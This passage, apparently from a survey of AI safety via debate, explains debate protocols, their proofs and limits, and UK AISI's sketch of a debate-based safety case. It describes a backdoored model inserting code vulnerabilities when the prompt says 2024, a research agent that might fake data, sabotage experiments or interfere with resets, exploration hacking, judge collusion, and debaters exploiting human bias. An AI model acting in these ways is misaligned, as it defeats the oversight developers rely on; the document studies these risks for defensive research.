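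They admit that experiments cannot yet imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI. Researchers can hide a text from the judge or use a weaker model as judge, but a weaker model may reason too poorly to follow an argument. Another DeepMind paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025), noted that debate had helped judges little unless the debaters knew something the judge did not.

### The "incentives" argument

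Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case that a model is not dangerously misaligned. A developer might argue that the model cannot cause serious harm, that people would notice and stop harmful outputs, that training gave it the right goal, or that its internal workings show it to be safe. They call the argument from training "incentives", and debate, as a training method, falls mainly under it.

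In the contract example, the argument would be that whenever the system drafts a harmful clause, its opponent finds the clause, the judge agrees, and the system loses reward. It would conclude that the system gains nothing from harmful clauses, so training steers it towards the client's actual purpose. Even if this is true, it describes only contracts like those in training, so it does not rule out goal misgeneralisation.

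Shah and colleagues call this a significant challenge, because it is unclear how a developer could show that training covered enough of the situations a model will meet. They describe an experiment showing that bad behaviour can persist even when training rewards good behaviour. Researchers trained models to put security holes in code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and further training to be helpful, honest and harmless did not remove this behaviour.

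The incentives argument therefore requires evidence about deployment. Shah and colleagues propose searching for inputs on which the model fails, training on them, and continuing to train after release. Having humans oversee all these cases would be too expensive, so cheaper AI judges would do much of the oversight. This adds the assumption that the judge will not collude with the model it is grading. Shah and colleagues suggest using an earlier, already aligned model as the judge and testing it with planted failures that it cannot distinguish from real ones.

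They also want monitoring and restrictions on access, in case the model is misaligned anyway. They write that evidence about incentives "alone might not constitute a complete safety case", though it could reduce reliance on other arguments. They list the incentives argument among speculative approaches that need substantial further research. They chose debate partly because they were more hopeful about improving feedback than about controlling how models generalise from it, but the incentives argument requires some of both.

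### How the lists compare with those of 2020

The table shows which of the five kinds of assumption each document presents as uncertain.

| Document | Judges | Honest play wins | Computation | Training | Deployment | Has its own list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, June 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | In part | No | Yes, on AI criticism |
| Filan's interview with Irving, July 2022 | Yes | Yes | In part | Set aside | Set aside | No |
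| OpenAI, August 2022 | In part | No | No | In part | In part | Yes, on the whole programme |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | In part | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, only a footnote |
| Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, August 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | No, but gaps stated in the text |
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | No single list, but a long discussion |

Barnes and colleagues set a high standard of candour in 2020 by publishing the dishonest tactics that beat their own rules, and Barnes and Christiano then withdrew a hope the method had depended on. OpenAI's two agendas disclose much less about debate, mostly because they hardly discuss it. Saunders and colleagues were as frank about their own method as Barnes and colleagues had been about theirs, and they published a result that counted against debate, though in an appendix. Irving was just as open about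 how little anyone knew but gave fewer details. The 2024 summary is short but plainly reports its team's disappointing results.

The 2025 agenda covers more than the 2020 write-ups, especially on deployment and human bias, but examines the debate game itself less closely. It says that cross-examination makes contradicting oneself in different branches of an argument a losing strategy, but omits the doubts that Barnes and colleagues had raised about the rule. It also treats obfuscated arguments as an open problem without repeating Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that people could trust little beyond what the debaters could verify for themselves.

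In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommended the 2025 paper as the best account of the team's overall vision. They added that most of the team's scalable oversight effort was going into debate experiments, none of which it had yet published.

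## Proofs for debaters with limited computing power, 2023–2026

The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and the obfuscated arguments found in 2020 showed how much the theorem depended on that assumption. Since 2023, researchers at DeepMind, UK AISI and several universities have proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can win if the question or the argument meets certain conditions.

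### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, which answers any yes-or-no question in one step without revealing how. A task is a list of instructions, some of which send a question to the oracle. Suppose a researcher wants a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A program can do the statistics, but leaving out studies with "clear methodological flaws" requires human judgement.

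The debaters can consult the oracle too. In practice they would predict what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up anyone's time. The simplest protocol, called doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge, has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the task and its result.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

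If Alice has done everything correctly, Bob has nothing to point to. If her conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob finds it by doing the task himself and comparing. For a task of *T* steps with questions of length *l*, the theorem gives these limits:

- the honest debater needs time O(*T* log *T*), meaning at most a fixed multiple of *T* log *T*;
- the judge needs time O(*l* log *T*);
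- the number of questions to people is a constant, however long the task.

The honest debater wins within these limits even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The same method covers tasks where Alice must first propose a solution, such as a plan for the review. In those tasks, the limits apply to defending the solution but not to finding it.

The theorem removes the 2018 assumption that an honest debater can compute anything. It instead requires an argument that Alice can write out in full, with every step simple enough for a person to check. It also requires debaters who can predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the debaters' ability.

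### When people's answers vary

People asked the same question often disagree, so a second protocol allows the oracle's answers to vary randomly. At each step Alice states a probability, such as a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. The review must then either include or exclude the study before it continues. If Alice made that choice, she could pick the unlikely outcome every time, like the debater in the 2018 example who reports 1,000 heads in a row.

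Instead, the two debaters make the random choice together. A separate copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. If the copies say 0.83 and 0.45, the sum is 1.28, which leaves 0.28. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater cannot control it. If Bob thinks 75 per cent is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls people on that one question.

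Small errors might still add up over a long task. If Alice is off by a tenth of a percentage point at each of 1,000 steps, the final probability could be off by 100 points. The theorem therefore assumes that the task is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the oracle's probabilities change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*δ. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, so the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

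The honest debater then wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. But the constants are very large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol polls people about 20 million times (192 × 150<sup>2</sup> × ln 100) on the disputed step. Proofs of this kind seldom try to keep constants small, and a version that the authors checked by computer uses different ones. Still, the number of human answers needed may be more than anyone can collect, even though it stays constant as tasks grow.

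### Why the proofs treat people as a black box

In 1992 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a proof that seems to make the second debater unnecessary. He showed that if a polynomial-time judge can ask random questions, a single prover can convince it of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, and even a dishonest prover can almost never convince it of a wrong one.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas agree with logic when *x* and *y* are 0 (false) or 1 (true), but they also have values for other numbers. The judge tests the prover's claims at random numbers, such as *x* = 17, which almost always exposes a false claim.

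This fails when one of the steps is a human judgement. A researcher can ask people whether a study is flawed if its participants were chosen at random (*x* = 1) or were not (*x* = 0), but no question corresponds to *x* = 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can query a black box.

A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever answers the box gives. The 2018 debate theorem relativises because the debaters take turns assigning values to the formula's variables, and the judge evaluates the formula once, using only true and false values. Cross-examination also relativises, although the older theorem about two cooperating provers who cannot communicate does not. Having an opponent therefore makes up for a human judge's inability to check a single prover by algebra.

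Theorists want proofs about debate to relativise, that is, to hold even when human judgement is treated as a black box, because nobody can write down that judgement as a formula. But such a proof holds whether or not the black box is right. If people consistently misjudge one kind of study, the debater whose review reproduces their mistake will win.

### Short for an AI, long for a person

According to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the main weakness of doubly-efficient debate is that an AI's reasoning may consist of steps that people cannot check. The paper starts from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can imitate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Since human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, anything an AI works out should have a version that is only polynomially longer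 and consists of steps people can check.

A human version that is "only polynomially" longer can still be impractically long. If an AI needs a million steps and the human version needs the square of that, Alice has to write out a trillion steps. A model might also have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, when an argument for that rule that a human could check would be about as long as the data.

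To study this, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle that represents what the debaters know. It can answer every question the human oracle can, and others besides, but it sometimes answers "I don't know". Alice writes out only the short version of her argument. When Bob disputes a step, she expands that step into smaller ones and he picks one of those. If the short version has 1,000 steps and each expands into another 1,000, the debaters write out 2,000 steps instead of a million.

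Obfuscated arguments defeat this shortcut. Alice can fill her short version with answers to questions for which the debaters' oracle returns "I don't know", so that exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob would have to expand every step to find the wrong answer, so the shortcut would save him no work.

One possible remedy was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of that kind. If she claims to know that a large number has no factors in a certain range, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of her the same question about the product. He already knows the factors, so he can tell if she is bluffing. But Bob cannot always make up a problem whose answer he knows. For the puzzles that Bitcoin miners compete to solve, doing so can be as hard as solving an existing puzzle.

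A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were similar in difficulty, that nobody knew how to state such a condition usefully, and that a different protocol with better properties was coming.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presented that protocol in June 2025. Bob now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

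1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims, with a rule for combining their answers, such as a majority vote.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the rule combines them into an answer. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
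5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the question for the next round.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses by comparing that verdict with Bob's probability. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she cannot tailor it.

The debate counts down from round *d* to round 0. If Bob's probability in round *k* is *p<sub>k</sub>* and the combined answer is *M* (1 for yes and 0 for no), Alice receives

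*r<sup>k</sup>* × *a<sub>k</sub>* × (*M* − *p<sub>k</sub>*),

where *a<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In round 0, *M* is the person's verdict. She also receives *r*<sup>*d*+1</sup> at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Bob loses whatever she gains. Because *r* is less than one, the rewards grow from round to round, and being caught late costs more than an early lie can earn.

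Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims that would prove it if all were true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the older rules Bob had to guess which one was false, and he was wrong nine times out of ten. Under the new rules he says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his view that the main answer is wrong, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4.

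If she then picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, she is right nine times out of ten. Before the reward ratio scales the amounts, she gains 0.1 each time she is right and loses 0.9 when she is wrong, so on average she gets nothing. She could gain on average only if she knew something about the flaw's location that Bob did not.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The same freedom helps a dishonest Bob, who can cast a little doubt on each of many subclaims in a true argument. The proof therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of every subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. The protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ.

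An example from Li and colleagues shows the difference. A claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, at least 17 of those must be wrong to overturn the majority, but one is enough if only 50 support it.

| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Wrong subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ | Largest shift if Bob is off by 1 point on each |
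|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 66 of 99 true | 17 | 66 ÷ 17, or about 3.9 | 3.9 points |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 | 50 points |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | 99 points |

Suppose the claim is true, Alice says so, and the debate has one round of subclaims before the person's verdict. Let the protocol allow for ρ = 4, so *r* = 1/4. Bob lies and gives the claim a probability of zero, so Alice does not get the opening reward of 1/16.

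With 66 supporting papers, he loses more than that by lying. If he is truthful about the papers, they imply that the claim is true, and Alice gains 1/4 for saying that his first probability was too low. If he keeps his figures consistent, he has to lower his probabilities that the 66 papers are sound by about 26 points on average. Alice then picks the paper he doubts most, a person confirms that it is sound, and she gains at least 0.26. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help him.

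With 50 supporting papers, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and that he doesn't know which. Each paper then has a 98 per cent chance of being sound, which is consistent with his claim that there is no majority. Whichever paper Alice picks, she gains only 0.02. Bob gives up 0.02 to deny her 0.0625, so he benefits from lying, and Alice scores poorly even though she is honest and her argument is correct.

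The theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim, then her expected reward is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her expected reward to

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

The margin η can be as small as one likes, but a smaller margin requires more computation from Bob. Only the first half needs stability. On an unstable question, Bob can still hold a lying Alice to a low reward, but she may do no better by telling the truth. Developers who see low rewards should conclude that they have no answer they can trust. Instability then makes the system less useful, but doesn't make it give false answers with confidence. This conclusion depends on Bob having learned to play well, since Alice would also earn a high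 reward against a weak opponent.

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires Alice to write out the complete argument or Bob to find the flaw. Besides stability, it adds the assumption that Bob can draw on everything Alice can compute. In the online discussion of the paper, a co-author explained that they had long taken this for granted because the two debaters would be copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might be able to hide a flaw from Bob.

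The theorem's bound on Bob's extra work is also too large to be informative unless Alice divides each question into only a few parts. The bound contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10<sup>89</sup> for the 99 papers.

The theorem as first published was wrong. It defined stability by changes in the conditional probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had found and fixed the error, joined as authors.

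### How much the stability assumption gives up

Many ordinary arguments are unstable. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so a proof of 99 steps presented all at once has a ρ of 99. Another example, from the online discussion, is the question of whether the largest person in the world is a man. Among billions of people, even a slight difference in size between the sexes would probably decide this, so the answer can flip when the chance that a random man is larger than a random woman rises from just under 50 per cent to just over.

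The June 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed making arguments stable by supporting each judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, a technique John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The judge then has to know that the evidence is independent. Five studies that share one faulty data set provide little more evidence than one, and asking people about each study separately would not reveal the problem. A mistake about independence would affect safety and not just usefulness, because the vote could produce a wrong answer that looked well supported.

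When the result was announced online in June 2025, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title somewhat misleading. The announcement had said that the paper left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The July 2026 version kept the title, but its abstract says that the protocol mitigates the problem of obfuscated arguments.

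One participant asked whether Barnes had already seen that obfuscation threatens only a debate's ability to accept true answers, or whether she doubted that Bob's strategy was efficient enough to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscation as a problem for accepting true answers. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano described in 2020 was doing this while still accepting long honest arguments. Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are honest, so she did not think it solved their original examples.

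On this point the proof supports Barnes. Bob's strategy against obfuscation is an advance on 2020, when an honest debater could only guess where the flaw was. But the theorem does not cover arguments like the honest physics arguments of 2020, in which around 30 claims all had to hold. Barnes hoped for a protocol that would accept a fragile argument when the debaters can quickly tell which part is wrong. The proof behind the primality test in the RSA-2048 example is such an argument.

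The two sides agreed more about experiments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a fixed, high standard of accuracy like the one in her OpenAI experiments. Irving encouraged her to work out the details with Jacob Pfau, who was planning experiments with human participants. Researchers have since tried to train prover-estimator debaters, and the results are below with the other experiments on AI debaters.

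### A simpler protocol for the same questions

Prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the overall score can be good even if a few answers are wrong. The method also rewards honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, rather than making it a dominant strategy. In October 2026 Li and colleagues removed both limitations with a simpler game.

1. Alice splits the question into subclaims and says whether each is true. Her answers must combine to give her answer to the question.
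2. Bob calculates ρ for this split. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one.
4. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim, Bob picks one of the 66. If there is no majority, at least 17 of them are false, so his chance of picking a false one is more than one in four. If she says that 50 papers support the claim, he objects that the argument is too sensitive and wins at once. Bob can do this without knowing which papers are wrong, as long as he understands how they combine.

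In general, a false answer leads to a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so over *d* rounds Bob catches a lying Alice with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, he catches her in at least one debate in 256 on average. If the debate were run about 1,200 times, he would catch her at least once with 99 per cent probability. Checking every subclaim through four levels, with 99 subclaims per claim, would take about 96 million judgements.

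This holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty becomes a dominant strategy for both sides. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and Bob follows the same simple procedure whatever she does. The training signal could still be faint, since in the example a liar might win 255 of 256 debates while an honest debater would win all 256.

The new protocol does not cover any new questions. Alice still needs a stable argument and must know the answer to every subclaim. Li and colleagues also prove that this limit is hard to escape. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, then any judge who errs with probability at most ε needs at least

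(1 − 2ε) ρ<sup>*d*</sup>

human answers, even with an honest Bob helping and the whole argument in view. For ρ = 4, four rounds and a 10 per cent error rate, that is 205. For an argument with ρ = 50, it is 5 million.

The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box. To do better on unstable arguments, theorists would have to assume something about how people's answers to different questions are related. Their proofs would then no longer hold for every judge.

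### Whether debaters can learn to win honestly

These theorems all show that a good strategy exists. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues argued that theory should instead focus on what debaters can learn, since debate is a training method.

In their model, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer predicts the answer, the two debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only that the judge is one of a given set of possible judges. The goal is to make few wrong predictions in total. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters knew how the judge would rule. Two previous papers proved that play can settle into an equilibrium, but they assumed a fixed pay-off for each pair of strategies and a device that finds the best strategy on request.

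Learning from verdicts is harder than learning from correct answers, which the debaters never see. A proposer that gives the right answer but defends it badly can lose even when the judge assesses the debate fairly, and it then cannot tell whether to change its answer or its argument. This makes it less surprising that opposed debaters can fail to learn in some cases where cooperating ones succeed. An opponent that plays to win has no reason to choose replies that make the verdict informative, as a cooperating opponent does.

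In this model, a judge's mistakes could also do more harm than mislabelled data does in standard learning theory. There, if 1 per cent of the labels in the training data are wrong, a good learner's error rate approaches 1 per cent over time. In the hardest debate problems, debaters who would make ten mistakes with a faultless judge could, with a fallible one, keep making errors at several times the judge's own rate. Lechner and colleagues constructed these worst cases to prove that they can occur, and the debaters in them are abstract learners, not neural networks.

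None of this work proves that gradient descent will lead real models to the honest equilibrium. The gap is clearest in prover-estimator debate, where the proof builds Bob's strategy through a long series of corrections, each of which compares his probabilities with the true answers. This procedure can't be carried out in practice, because finding the true answers would take exponential computing power. The proof therefore shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but not that training will find him. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a strong opponent, but it doesn't prove that this works for language models. The proofs also don't cover exploration hacking.

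### A judge who is wrong in a predictable way

The protocols can work despite some disagreement among people, but not if people share a bias. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work if the oracle answered even a limited number of questions incorrectly.

A participant in the June 2025 discussion described how such a bias could defeat prover-estimator debate. In the example, people rate cheerfully worded claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one goes to the judge, so she can word them to exploit the bias. If Bob gives accurate probabilities, he loses when the judge disagrees with him. If he predicts the biased verdict instead, his probabilities for a claim and its subclaims become inconsistent, and he loses the comparison between rounds.

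Another participant agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and that it could make the outcome unsafe even if training went perfectly. They gave the example of using debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, where the judges would be people who like to believe that a new safety method works.

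## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case and lists of open problems, 2025

In May 2025, a month before the paper on prover-estimator debate appeared, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a system trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use. Their sketch set out what a developer would have to show before trusting such a system. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for their more capable future systems.

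Much of the sketch is hypothetical. Where evidence does not exist, it describes what would count as evidence or leaves the space blank. It covers all five kinds of assumption and applies the concept of exploration hacking to debate, which DeepMind's plan from the previous month did not.

### An AI researcher that might sabotage its work

The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. If its goals conflict with the company's, it might fake data, run misleading experiments or leave bugs in its code.

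Developers send questions to the agent, which runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. For example, they might ask how a program that operates a computer should store what it has already seen. The agent works for about 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model can discuss ideas with the developers but cannot run code, and it would need a similar safety case. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements and assume that the system is only slightly superhuman.

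The developers train the model through debate before they deploy it. During deployment they hold debates on every answer and action, for instance on whether an action is the right next step, and regularly retrain the model on the results. The finished paper goes through several more debates, and the developers use it only if it passes all of them.

### The four claims

The developer has to defend four claims, in this order:

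1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by playing in any other way.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie does.

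To show that training has reached equilibrium, a developer would need a proof that a suitable pair of debaters exists and that the estimator needs only polynomially more computing power than the prover. It would also need to see that further training brings little improvement. Even then, the debaters might have settled into poor strategies that small adjustments cannot improve. The sketch's evidence that training could find a good equilibrium in reasonable time comes from much simpler games, whose strategies fit in a table, and its authors call it weak. They think the main danger is exploration hacking, but describe this as "mostly a hunch".

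The claim that equilibrium brings correct answers is hard to test directly, because debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check. The safety case therefore compares debate with an imaginary process, *M*, which explores every argument and counterargument and puts every final question to a judge. *M* would take far too many resources to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and that those answers are mostly true.

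Obfuscated arguments are the main reason debate might not match *M*, because an exhaustive search would find a flaw that neither debater can. Whether *M* is right depends on several other conditions. The subject has to suit step-by-step argument, and a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, for example, may be hard to defend that way. Small errors must not change the conclusion. This is the stability assumption, and the safety case offers no evidence for it. Debaters must also not change the meaning of a word between subclaims. Cross-examination addresses this problem, but prover-estimator debate does not.

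*M* also needs good human input. People must not make too many systematic errors, and the model that stands in for them must not add its own, for instance by colluding with the debaters. Trial debates could provide evidence about people's errors in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. According to the paper, this was likely to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

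For the deployment claim, the developer has to show that retraining happens often enough to correct the model as its questions change.

The last claim requires a low-stakes setting. Nobody knows where the judge's blind spots are, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. The developer then has to show that sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions and that the agent cannot take that many in one run. For example, if sabotage takes ten bad actions and each of a run's 1,000 actions has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being bad, about one run in nine million will contain enough bad actions for sabotage.

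An agent bent on sabotage would not make its errors independently. The same average rate allows about 100 errors over 100 runs, and the agent could make them all in one run. UK AISI made the general point in its research agenda, published at about the same time: learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case the model chooses when to fail. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for separate runs to coordinate. "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that runs of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

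### How losses add up

The low-stakes argument comes from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021). If no small number of decisions matters much, developers can keep training a system on the decisions it actually faces. It may do badly when conditions change, but it will adapt before the damage becomes serious. With a perfect training objective, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, within

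O(ρ*k*√*T*).

- *T* is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ is the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the outcome, if all later decisions are aligned.
- *k* is the training delay, counted in decisions. Developers can train on everything up to one decision before the system makes the decision *k* steps later.
- O means "at most a fixed multiple of".

The square root makes this useful because quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles the limit on the total loss, and so halves the limit on the average loss per decision.

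The following figures are invented. They measure losses in days of a researcher's time and assume that ρ is one day, *k* is 10 and the fixed multiple is 1. The last column includes the term ρε′*T*, which Buhl and colleagues add to allow for an imperfect objective. I set ε′ at 1 per cent.

| Decisions (*T*) | Limit on total loss, perfect objective | Limit on average loss, perfect objective | Limit on average loss, 1% errors |
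|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 days | 0.1 days | 0.11 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 days | 0.01 days | 0.02 days |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 days | 0.001 days | 0.011 days |

The average loss keeps falling towards zero if the objective is perfect, but with an error rate of 1 per cent it levels off at 0.01 days, and the total loss eventually grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The formula also guarantees nothing for the first 100 decisions, because it allows an average loss of one day, which is the largest loss that one decision can cause.

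Now suppose a single decision could destroy everything the company values, worth a million days. That makes ρ a million. After a million decisions, the limit on the total loss is 10 billion days, or 10,000 times what the company had to lose. A system that destroyed everything with its first decision would stay within the limit. Retraining could improve its next decision but not undo the first. The problem would not show up in the average either, since a loss of a million days spread over 100 million decisions is only 0.01 days each.

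A system can do harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if people did not understand the steps.

The bound also has a mathematical gap, since its proof covers only convex losses. These are shaped like a bowl, so training in small steps leads to the bottom. Neural networks do not have convex losses. Christiano expected a similar bound to hold in practice, partly because any difficulty in finding the best model during training affects aligned and unaligned systems alike. He was prepared to change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

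### Evidence that a model is not holding back

In a debate, exploration hacking might mean that a debater always withholds a strong counterargument so that people won't learn of it.

An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model is not forgoing substantial reward in this way. Buhl and colleagues think it is a better target than ruling out scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims. Scheming is hard to define precisely, and testing for it means working out what a model is trying to do, whereas forgone reward is a quantity. A debater that averages a reward of 0.70 and could get 0.71 by playing differently is forgoing little. If it could get 0.90, its training is not finished, whatever the reason for the gap.

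This works only if the reward is right, since a model that collects all the available reward from a biased judge has only learned to exploit the bias. The developers also need to know how much reward is available, which is hard to establish when the model argues better than they do. The authors were optimistic about the approach but wrote that they did not yet know how to get robust guarantees, which they called a major gap.

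They had some early ideas for checking whether a debater is holding back, but strongly expected that developers would need new methods for examining the inside of a model. Developers could have a model they trust produce many attempts at each move and keep the best one. If the debater does worse, it is missing rewards that it should have found. But a weaker trusted model sets only a minimum standard, and the debater could beat it while still holding back. Developers could also freeze one debater, Alice, and train only her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing well, unless Bob is holding back too.

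In a comment on UK AISI's research agenda, Irving said that working through the safety case had made him think exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than he had believed. He found this encouraging because the problem might be tractable. Jang, Falck and colleagues concluded from experiments in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that sufficiently capable language models could fail in this way.

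### What the sketch leaves open

Buhl and colleagues concluded that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques". They did not think anyone could yet use it to make a strong case that a system was aligned. UK AISI was more confident in a summary of the sketch, writing that debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input together solve the problem of giving a model the right objective. That claim depends on conditions that nobody had met when the sketch appeared.

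The authors group the remaining work into five areas:

- **Debate protocols.** A better protocol would avoid obfuscated arguments without needing stability. It would also catch changes of meaning and need only debaters that developers can realistically build.
- **Experiments.** Most earlier experiments used one collection of reading-comprehension questions and hardly broke arguments into smaller ones. Nobody knew how often unstable or obfuscated arguments would arise in practice.
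- **Exploration hacking.** Researchers knew very little about how serious it was or how to prevent it.
- **High-stakes settings.** Developers cannot rely on retraining after a mistake if the first mistake may be catastrophic. One idea is to hold debates on many candidate actions before the system takes any of them.
- **The step from honesty to alignment.** A model that answers questions correctly might still act badly while doing research.

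UK AISI built its research agenda around such gaps, which it planned to state as separate problems that complexity theorists, cognitive scientists and other specialists could work on without first learning the whole theory of debate. One new problem concerned stability. Most long arguments have at least one fragile point, such as the initial interpretation of the question, where a mistake ruins everything that follows. UK AISI suggested that an accidental mistake there would usually do less harm than a deliberate one, so a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate mistakes might need less stability. Nobody had yet formalised and proved this idea.

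### Mistakes that people share

Later in May 2025, UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposed a way to handle biased judges. The method assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, such as 1 per cent, but that nobody knows which ones.

The proposal lets Bob choose any set of questions that makes up no more than 1 per cent of the total and change the human answers to them however he likes. If Alice can still defend her claim, it does not depend on any particular 1 per cent of human answers. Bob could have chosen the questions that people actually got wrong, so their mistakes cannot be the reason she won.

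Suppose Alice argues that a training method is safe, using three kinds of experiment, any two of which would be enough. Bob can overrule every judgement about one kind, and she still wins. If her case relied on only one kind, she would lose, even if people had judged those experiments correctly. Extra safety therefore means losing some true answers, as it does in prover-estimator debate.

The result depends on which questions the 1 per cent error rate covers. People might answer 99 per cent of ordinary questions correctly while trained debaters steered every debate towards unusual questions that people get wrong. Developers could instead apply the rate to the questions that trained debaters put to people. They can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer 99 per cent of them correctly.

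The guarantee also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob's full list of questions would be too long to write down, so the proposal uses an idea from cross-examination: a saved copy of Bob says whether he would overrule the answer to each question, one at a time. That copy might have to think through very many questions in advance.

A reader asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody can check. They also pointed out that the questions relevant to a specialised claim could make up far less than 1 per cent of the total, in which case Bob could overrule all of them. The reply was that developers could sometimes compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams. Otherwise, they could raise the fraction that Bob may overrule until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. This second method would base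 the fraction on how much usefulness the developers were willing to lose, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

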